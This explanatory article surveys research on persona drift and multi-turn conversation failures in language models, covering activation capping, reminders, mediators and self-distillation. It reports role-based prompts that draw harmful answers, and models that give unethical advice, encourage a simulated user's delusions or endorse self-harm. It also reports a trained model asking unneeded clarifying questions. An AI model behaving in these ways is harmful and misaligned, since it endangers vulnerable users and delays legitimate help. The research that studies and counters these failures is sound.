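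Some assigned characters fade during a long conversation. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave three models a sarcastic or a cold character. The sarcastic replies became less hostile over time, especially from the DeepSeek and GPT models, and the cold ones became warmer and more human-like in all three. The replies moved towards each model's default manner.

Whether a model keeps an assigned character may also depend on where the character is described. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a failure in which the character remained in an agent's conversation but no longer had its privileged position at the system level. The paper suggests that this position normally helps tie the character to the agent.

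### Finding the default character inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They did this in four steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Every prompt came with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role, plus 1,200 from the model as itself.
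2. Another model judged how fully each reply played its role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.
3. They averaged the activations over each role's replies, which gave one vector per role.
4. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average for the default replies:

v = mean(default replies) − mean(role vectors)

The result, v, is the *Assistant Axis*. How far a reply's activations lie along it measures how closely the model resembles its default self.

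Any two averages will differ somewhat, so the researchers checked whether this difference was meaningful. They searched for the direction along which the role vectors vary most, without labeling the default character. In all three models, this direction ran from roles such as bard or ghost to roles such as consultant or reviewer, and the default character lay almost at the consultant and reviewer end.

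Pushing the activations along the axis also changed the models' behaviour. Qwen normally names Alibaba as its developer when asked to act as an economist and explain where it came from. Pushing its activations away from the default made it claim to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

Even in base models, the axis favours helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. This supports part of the role-play account, because post-training seems to have built the assistant from characters already in the training text.

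### Which conversations move a model away from its default

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had a stronger model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns per conversation, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The tested model had no system prompt.

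The models moved far from their default character in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, but only slightly in coding and writing conversations, where they stayed within its normal range. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

The researchers could predict much of where the model's next reply would fall on the axis from the content of the user's latest message alone (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction). Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near its default. Emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its experiences and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away.

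This makes "drift" a slightly misleading word. If the latest message largely determines the model's position, the model may be responding to user messages that become more personal as the conversation goes on, rather than changing on its own. The researchers point out that each message also depends on the conversation before it, so their analysis can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation.

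The shift can also reverse. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. After the user asked a series of ordinary how-to questions, Qwen returned to its default range. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. This is what one would expect if Qwen had a settled default, but it is only one example.

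Distance from the default makes harmful replies possible. In one experiment, the first turn contained a role and a harmless question, and the second contained a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In longer case studies, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's delusions, and Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind.

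### Holding a model near its default

Lu and colleagues' remedy, *activation capping*, sets a minimum position on the axis. At each token, the software changes an activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1 and τ is the minimum value allowed for h·v. If τ is 5, the formula adds 3 units of v when h·v is 2 and changes nothing when h·v is above 5. The researchers had to do this in several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

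They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that use a role to get harmful answers, which normally work 65% to 89% of the time. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen stopped encouraging the delusions, and Llama recognised the signs of distress.

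Capping may impair models more than these tests show. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and minimums and reported the best, and other settings did reduce the models' abilities. They also didn't test fiction or role-play, where impairment is most likely because requests for a literary voice can move a model along the axis. A user who wants a convincing villain might get one who still sounds like an assistant. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, so only whoever runs the model can use it, and the researchers haven't tried it on frontier or reasoning models.

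### Very long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied far longer conversations, using 57 real sessions from 29 users of Claude Code or Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The main session has 1,242 turns. During it, the agent took thousands of steps on its own and the software compacted the context six times.

A question about the model's character would disturb the session it was meant to measure. The researchers therefore copied the context at 12 points, asked each question in a copy, and threw the copy away. The main questions were about the model as a programmer, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judging model scored each answer from 0 (a personal preference with no qualification) to 3 (a full disclaimer that an AI has no preferences). For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless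 filler text of the same length and layout. The gap between the two scores is their measure of drift:

gap = score after filler − score after the real session

| Model | After filler | After the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
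| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Of the 23 models tested, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Opus 4.1 did not drift, which Ding and colleagues call a pressing open question. The table suggests that it had little room to fall, since it scored below 1 even after filler. The session did make it comply less often when told to output a single command with no introduction, and its replies were 7 to 10 times as long as after filler.

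The scoring counts a disclaimer as the correct answer, although a company might reasonably train its model to name a favourite language. The models still identified themselves as AI, so their manner changed more than their self-description. All 23 models read a transcript produced by Claude, so the test partly measures how readily a model adopts another model's style. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, averaged over all 57 sessions, five judging models gave results from −0.12 to +0.17. The ranking of models varied less between judges. Among the newest models, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap (1.20), Claude Fable 5.1 a small one (0.16) and GPT-6 almost none (0.01).

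The change also came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. Text from an unrelated real session had about the same effect as the model's own history. This looks more like a quick response to the kind of text in the context than gradual drift.

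Users can't rely on compaction to restore a model's original manner. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, which is too small to count as a reset. But in the main session, the researchers measured 100 steps after each compaction. Since some models shift within 25 steps, compaction could have restored the default manner briefly before new work changed it again.

### Why coding looks stable in one study and not in the other

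Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models close to their default, while Ding and colleagues found a shift in most models. Length (15 turns versus 1,242) can't explain most of the difference in results, because the shift often appeared within the first 25 steps.

The choice of models explains some of the difference between the two studies. Llama 3.3 70B was stable in both. But Qwen 3 32B was also tested in both, and it shifted in all 57 long sessions.

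A better explanation is that Lu and colleagues measured the model while it was answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question. A coding request keeps a model in its usual role whatever came before, but a question about its favourite language leaves more room for the earlier text to influence the answer. Both findings can therefore be true of the same conversation, because the model behaves normally while the user asks for code and the change becomes visible only when the user asks about something else.

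The two measures may also track different things. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations back along the Assistant Axis after a long session. The position on the axis recovered, but the answers didn't become more like the default, and their scores fell slightly. This is weak evidence against the axis, because they changed only one layer and capping had needed several. But it suggests that a normal position on the axis doesn't guarantee a normal manner.

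### When models talk to each other

A human user keeps bringing new subjects into a conversation. When two models talk to each other, each one's output is the other's input, so small tendencies can build up. If each message were 10% more effusive than the one before, then after 20 such increases the messages would be nearly seven times as effusive (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7).

The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" state in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic described in 2025. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in exchanges of symbols.

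Ko and Geiping looked for recurring end states more generally. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against a copy of themselves or a different model, and turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style. When models debated their own copies, these numbers were similar across models at first, then diverged as each model's debates moved towards a region typical of that model. The regions were similar when they repeated some debates or removed the instruction to take sides.

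When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way from its own usual end point to its partner's, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same.

The models' stated positions didn't follow one pattern. Some became more neutral, while Grok 4.1 held a strong position throughout. Twenty turns is also too short to show that a conversation has settled permanently. Still, the results fit the idea of a default character better than a pure role-play account, because the same model ends up in a similar place on different topics. But the default that emerges without a human user may not be the one the company intended, as the symbols from Claude Opus 4 suggest.

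### Does attention to early instructions fade?

The most common explanation for an instruction losing force is *attention decay*. To process a new token, the network takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and the weights add up to 1. If it weighted all tokens equally, an instruction of P tokens followed by t others would get the share

P / (P + t)

If a network weighted all tokens equally, a 200-token instruction would get half of the attention after 200 more tokens, 9% after 2,000 and 1% after 20,000. Real networks don't weight tokens equally, but every new token still takes a share of the same total.

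Li and colleagues proposed attention decay as an explanation in 2024, after finding that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of talking to itself. Their remedy guarantees the system prompt a minimum share of the attention. *Rhea* (2025) treats attention decay as one of three interacting causes, along with early errors that spread and a shift of focus towards the topic of the latest message. In its example, a user asks for every reply to begin with the letter o, and the model obeys once and then stops.

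Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the fading directly in small models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by exactly the same text and compared its internal states along the way. The difference shrank roughly as

difference ∝ t^(−α)

If the model attended equally to every token and the prompt's information had no other route, α would be 1, and ten times as much text would leave a tenth of the difference. In the deeper layers of the trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7, so 20% to 28% of the difference would remain. It fades more slowly because later tokens take in some of the prompt's information and pass it on.

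Increasing the network's attention to the prompt stopped or reversed the fading in Xiang's experiments. It also made models follow instructions better, though they sometimes repeated the instruction in their replies. This is evidence that reduced attention is a cause of the fading, but extra attention might strengthen an instruction no matter what had weakened it. In conversations of several turns, a boost that grew with the length of the text helped no more than a constant one with the same average. If the main problem were that longer text dilutes attention to the prompt, the growing boost should have helped more.

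Xiang's method also doesn't capture how an instruction shapes the model's own replies in a real conversation, because the text after the two prompts was identical and written by people. After three sarcastic replies, a model can stay sarcastic even if it hardly attends to the original request.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) raise another objection, arguing that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. In conversations of about eight to ten turns, they compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the standard for keeping to the goal. The difference stayed within a range that varied by model. They describe this as an equilibrium, in which a large divergence tends to shrink.

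Their main statistical test for such a restoring force is weak. They found that a high divergence on one turn was usually followed by a lower one on the next, but random variation around a fixed level produces the same pattern. The distance from GPT-4.1 also includes differences between models that are unrelated to the goal. The results do show that divergence needn't keep rising over ten turns. Both this and the quick early loss of a stylistic request are compatible with attention decay, because the share P / (P + t) falls steeply at first and then flattens.

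Attention decay can't explain every kind of drift, however. Lu and colleagues' experiment used no system prompt, so the models that changed in therapy-like conversations had no early instruction to pay less attention to. At most, attention decay explains why an instruction loses force, and therefore why a model asked to play a role slips back towards its default.

### When and how to remind a model of its role

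If an instruction fades, the simplest response is to repeat it. Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. This lowered divergence for most models, although in some cases it rose again later.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about a day at school. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judging models rated 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54. The reminders came either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting level.

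| Reminder | When | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences: remember your persona | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The same two sentences | When the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| The full description again | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| The full description again | When the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
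| New advice on what to correct | When the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period after the second rating, when reminders could first have an effect. All the reminders helped, but none stopped the decline. Waiting for signs of drift had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, and it led to more reminders. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than the two sentences.

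The tailored advice worked best by a wide margin. A separate model received the symptoms the student was now showing too little or too much, and wrote two to four sentences about them. But the judges scored those same 18 symptoms, so the advice told the model how to do better on the test. The researchers also tested the advice only with reminders triggered by the score. It isn't clear how well this approach would work for a character without a ready-made questionnaire.

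Some of the decline may also be realistic. A real student might mention fewer symptoms too after describing the most eventful parts of the day, and the study has no human conversations for comparison.

The software showed each of these reminders to the model for a single reply and then removed it. The score fell by about 5 points between ratings without a new reminder, and rose by 0.8 points on average when the reminder repeated the full description. Repeating the description therefore halted the decline but didn't restore the original character. If lost attention were the whole cause, one might expect a larger recovery, although the reminder was present for only one of the two student replies in each rating.

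A reminder can have a longer-lasting effect if it stays in the context. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens into their coding sessions to tell the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and show it how to answer with a bare command. For Claude Sonnet 5, this raised the score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3, and the effect held for about 100 messages. Part of this increase is unsurprising, because the reminder almost dictates the answer to a question about a favourite language. However, exchanges in the same format about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16. Any fresh, disciplined exchange seems to partly restore the model's usual manner.

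On four Claude models, the reminder also worked slightly better as a recent user message than a similar one did in the system prompt, scoring 3.00 against 2.57 in the clearest case.

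## Ways to keep a conversation consistent

Repeating an instruction can help when the model starts to follow it less closely, and recording the secret number before a guessing game can prevent the model from changing it later. Neither method helps when a user's request is spread over several messages, or when the model keeps relying on a guess it made early in the conversation. To address those problems, users can restart the conversation, software can rewrite it, and developers can train models on dialogue.

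### Starting again with one request

A user can open a new chat and put everything that still applies into the first message. Laban and colleagues recommend repeating the same information in a new chat ("If time allows, try again"). They also recommend merging the requirements into one instruction first ("Consolidate before retrying"). The user can ask the model to write this instruction.

In the onion task, the user mentions 4 bags, then proposes 2 and drops the idea. By the end, the context holds six user messages and the model's replies, perhaps including a calculation with 2 bags. The restarted conversation would contain only this:

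> How much does a chef spend on 4 bags of onions if each bag weighs 50 pounds and onions cost $1.50 a pound?

The new request leaves out the 2 bags completely. This matters because Chen and colleagues found that withdrawn ideas do some harm even in a single message.

If the model writes the consolidated request, the user should check it for things the model invented, such as pastries that Andrew never baked. The user also has to copy over anything still needed from the old replies, such as a draft or a list of references.

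Starting a new conversation removes the text that usually causes the model to repeat earlier errors, follow withdrawn requirements or drift. It can't recover a secret that the model never chose. The model may give an opinion that isn't influenced by the user's earlier pressure, unless the new message repeats that pressure.

Trying again also raises the chance of getting a correct answer. If a task succeeds in 60% of conversations, and the attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts succeeds 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). A second attempt only helps users who can recognise the right answer, for example by running the code. Laban and colleagues themselves call both strategies cumbersome workarounds. People who are still working out what they want can't use the second strategy, because they don't yet have a complete request.

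### Rewriting the conversation before the model answers

Software can consolidate the request for the user. Liu, Zhu and colleagues built a system in which a model called the mediator reads the transcript and writes a complete request in the user's voice. A second model, the assistant, answers that request without seeing the original conversation.

The mediator follows a short list of rules. To produce them, the researchers took five examples of each kind of task and paired a failed conversation with the single-message version that the assistant had solved. Another model compared the two and wrote general advice for rewriting. Under one list, the mediator takes facts only from the user, ignores the AI's replies, and removes words such as "oh" and "actually".

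| Model | One full message | Several turns | Several turns with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator closed between 55% and 62% of the gap. It added 40 to 46 points on commands to other software, but only 8 to 13 on maths. On GPT-4o-mini, it did much better than a summary of the conversation (54.7) or Mem0, a memory system that stores and retrieves facts (56.5). Some of the gain may be specific to the test, because the rules were derived using the test's own original prompts as the successful versions.

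If the mediator misinterprets the user's request, the assistant cannot detect the error. For example, if the mediator misses "Ignore that revision" and rewrites the request for 2 bags, the assistant correctly calculates $150 for the wrong request. The user sees a confident answer but not the rewritten request, so they cannot see where the error came from either.

Such failures may be common. If GPT-5.2 solves a perfectly rewritten request as often as an original one, its score of 72.6 implies that more than a fifth of the rewrites lost or distorted something important. This rough estimate suggests that working out the request remains hard even when a separate model does it.

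Ignoring the model's replies also causes trouble when the user refers to them. A mediator that followed this rule strictly couldn't interpret "The second one is not working", because the list is in an old reply. An assistant that has no access to its earlier answers can't stay consistent with them, so the system could reduce errors about requirements but make self-contradictions more likely. Software could ask users to approve the rewritten request, which would let them catch mistakes but add a step to the conversation.

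### Rewarding the whole conversation

Developers can instead train the model to handle dialogue better. Ordinary post-training is probably one reason models answer too early. If a judge scores each reply separately, a full answer usually looks more helpful than a clarifying question, even if the question would lead to a better answer two turns later.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to a request for a Python function that splits a text file into words. The first supplies a program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The second asks what the user needs. A helpfulness judge preferred the first reply. Both replies scored zero on their code, because the first program was wrong and the second reply contained no program. The second reply scored much higher once the researchers simulated the next two or three turns, in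 which the user's answers led to a correct program.

Their training method therefore rewards a reply for the conversations that follow it:

value of a reply = average of R over simulated continuations

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

Task success compares the final result with the user's goal. The middle term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A judging model scores engagement from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user in the continuations. Training then makes replies with higher values more likely.

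The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the same model instructed to ask questions. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5% on maths and from 11% to 13% on code.

Unlike most experiments on sharded tasks, this one also included open-ended writing by real people. The 201 participants wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. Ratings of the original model fell in later turns, while those of the trained model rose. Higher satisfaction doesn't prove that the documents were better, though. In the experiment described earlier, clarifying questions made people more likely to accept a faulty paragraph.

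The training also made the model ask when it didn't need to. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant complained of having to repeat information. The method reduces early guesses, but the researchers didn't test whether it helps when users withdraw a request or press the model to change its opinion.

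### Self-distillation, step by step

Rewards for whole conversations don't show the model which words caused a good or bad result. *Self-distillation* gives feedback on every token of an answer. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher that reads the complete task in one message and a student that reads the dialogue. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. A simulated user reveals a task in pieces, and the student replies after each one.
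2. After the last piece, the student writes its final answer.
3. The software gives the student's answer to the teacher as well. At each position in the answer, both copies compute probabilities for the next token.
4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. When training ends, the developer discards the teacher, and the student answers users on its own.

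For an answer a₁ … aₙ, training reduces the average difference between the two sets of probabilities:

loss = (1/n) × Σ D( P(· | complete task, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁), P(· | dialogue, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) )

The first distribution is the teacher's and the second is the student's. D measures how much they differ and is zero if they are identical.

Suppose the answer so far is "The chef bought". The only number of bags in the teacher's input is 4, so the teacher gives "4" a probability of 97%. The student's input also includes the withdrawn proposal, so the student gives "4" 70% and "2" 28%. Training raises the student's probability of "4", whichever number the student sampled. These probabilities are invented, but they show how the student can learn to discount the proposal without a person labelling it as withdrawn.

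The teacher can be the same model as the student, because a model usually does better when it is given the complete task. A stronger teacher may not help. When Chen, Wu and Leskovec used ordinary distillation to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter one, the smaller model's accuracy on sharded maths fell from 39.2% to 30.7%.

### Three versions of the method

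In Chen, Wu and Leskovec's method, Found in Conversation, the model first learns from example conversations to hold off answering or to ask for a specific missing detail. In the second stage, the student writes its own replies to the early messages, but the teacher writes the final answer that both copies process. The first stage raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on sharded maths from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second raised it to 71.7%. When stock replies replaced the student's own early replies in the second stage, the score reached only 60.0%. The student seems to benefit from training on the kind of history it will create itself.

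In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also train the model's replies in the middle of the conversation. For those turns, the teacher is given the user's messages so far but none of the model's replies, so it can't copy an earlier mistake. At the last turn, it is also given the complete task. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four kinds of sharded task from 52.8% to 66.1%, compared with 61.6% without the training on middle turns. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar method to counter what they call "self-anchored drift", in which a model moves away from the task because of its own early assumptions.

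When a user proposes a change, Chen and colleagues' Intent-OPSD method gives the teacher the original task if the user rejects the proposal and the revised task if the user accepts it. Found in Conversation and MAIGO don't specify what to give the teacher in this case.

All three studies trained Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a partial comparison on maths problems spread over several turns:

| Method | What the teacher reads for the final answer | Before | After |
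|---|---|---|---|
| Found in Conversation | All the pieces, as a list | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| MAIGO | The user's messages without the model's replies, plus the complete task | 61.3% | 79.2% |
| Intent-OPSD | The complete task, including any accepted change | 34.0% | 54.4% |

Every method helped considerably, but these figures can't be used to rank them. The same model's starting score ranged from 34% to 61%, so the tests must differ in difficulty or marking. The training had little effect on how well most models answered complete requests. The clearest exception was the 3-billion-parameter Llama model in Found in Conversation, whose score on requests with their pieces joined together fell from 60.2% to 52.6%.

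### Rejected proposals remain difficult

Intent-OPSD raised average accuracy by 10.8 points over the four base models, from 40.3% to 51.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers to the same tasks reached 47.4%. After rejected proposals, however, Intent-OPSD scored 38.6% and ordinary fine-tuning 39.1%, so the more elaborate method had no advantage there. Its gains after a rejection also came mostly from one kind of task:

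| Task, after a rejected proposal | Base models, average | After Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 38.7% | 57.9% |
| Database | 23.1% | 29.7% |
| Maths | 33.5% | 35.2% |
| Code | 30.5% | 31.5% |

On maths, Qwen3-8B's correct answers fell from 39 out of 103 to 24. When the user accepted the change, its accuracy on the same problems rose from 54% to 64%. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a milder version of the same pattern. Qwen3-8B may have learned to adopt the proposed number whatever the user decided next, but Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

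In a small test in Found in Conversation, the trained Llama-3.1-8B handled a different kind of change better. The simulated user gave false values and later corrected them, for example by changing the price of some shoes from $250 to $320. The model scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems without false values. But these corrections stated the right value, whereas after "Ignore that revision" the model has to find the earlier value that still applies.

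### Conversations without a complete request

Self-distillation needs something for the teacher to read, which in maths or database tasks is the original problem. Intent-OPSD also excludes training tasks that the teacher can't solve, and the MAIGO experiments leave out summaries and captions, which are harder to mark.

Many conversations never include a complete statement of what the user wants. Someone who is deciding whether to change jobs may not know what matters to them until they've talked it over. A developer could summarize the conversation afterwards and treat the summary as the original request, but it would include preferences that the conversation helped to form. Training the model to answer as if it had known those preferences from the start could teach it to skip the discussion.

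*CollabLLM* covers writing, but its simulated users still have a fixed goal, while a real writer might prefer a different article by the end of the conversation. For document editing, the researchers took 100 existing articles, gave the simulated user a summary, and scored each document by its similarity to the original article.

The part of MAIGO that trains middle turns could be easier to extend, because its teacher needs only the user's messages so far. But the teacher's input then leaves out the model's earlier replies. In twenty questions, it would lack the answers it had to stay consistent with, and a student trained to imitate it might contradict itself more often. Zheng and colleagues didn't test such games.

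### Should the model or the software manage the record?

Researchers disagree about whether models should learn to handle dialogue themselves or software should clean up the record for them. Laban and colleagues argue that models should handle it themselves, and ask developers to build ones that perform about as well over several turns as with one message, with an unreliability below 15 points at the normal temperature. They argue against relying on software because recaps and repetition recovered only part of the performance lost over several turns. But both methods add text to the old conversation and leave the model's earlier mistakes in place, so the result is little evidence against software that removes them.

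Chen, Wu and Leskovec also favour training, and object that software adds delay and depends on the wording of its prompts. They tried two instructions that told the model to wait until it had enough information, and two set-ups in which a second model judged when the first could answer. All four made Llama-3.1-8B worse, and one cut its accuracy from 44.7% to 4.4%. Phi-4, a larger model from Microsoft, gained about 7 points with either instruction. None of these methods rewrote the conversation or removed old replies, so they don't test the strongest alternative to training.

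Liu, Zhu and colleagues doubt that training alone can close the gap between single messages and dialogues. Their stronger argument is that a mediator needs no training, so it works with a model that its user can't retrain. Huang and colleagues favour short, clean contexts, which software can provide by leaving out old replies. *MT-OSC* describes software that condenses the chat history in the background. The software cuts the text in ten-turn dialogues by up to 72%, and it narrowed the gap across 13 models.

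The best direct evidence for managing the record comes from Zheng and colleagues, although their own method is a form of training. They took an untrained model's conversations, deleted all its earlier replies, and had it write the last reply again. Deletion helped about as much as their training did for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Gain from deleting old replies | Gain from MAIGO training |
|---|---|---|
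| Actions | 37.7 points | 29.0 points |
| Maths | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Code | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Database | 5.0 | 7.8 |

The two experiments used different marking methods, so small differences between their results mean little. Training raised the maths score by 16.9 points when answers were marked directly, as in the deletion test. Sharded tasks also suit deletion unusually well, because the user supplies all the facts and rarely needs the model's old replies. In a real conversation, the software would have to identify which replies still matter, which requires much of the understanding that the model lacks.

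Training may remove the need for some of this software. GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash already handle code well over several turns, and Chen and colleagues think this may be due to recent progress in conversational coding. But the three self-distillation studies trained only models with 3 to 26 billion parameters, so the method's effect on the strongest models is unknown. Some jobs will still need software, because even a model that understands dialogue well can't reliably keep a randomly chosen secret number unless something stores it.
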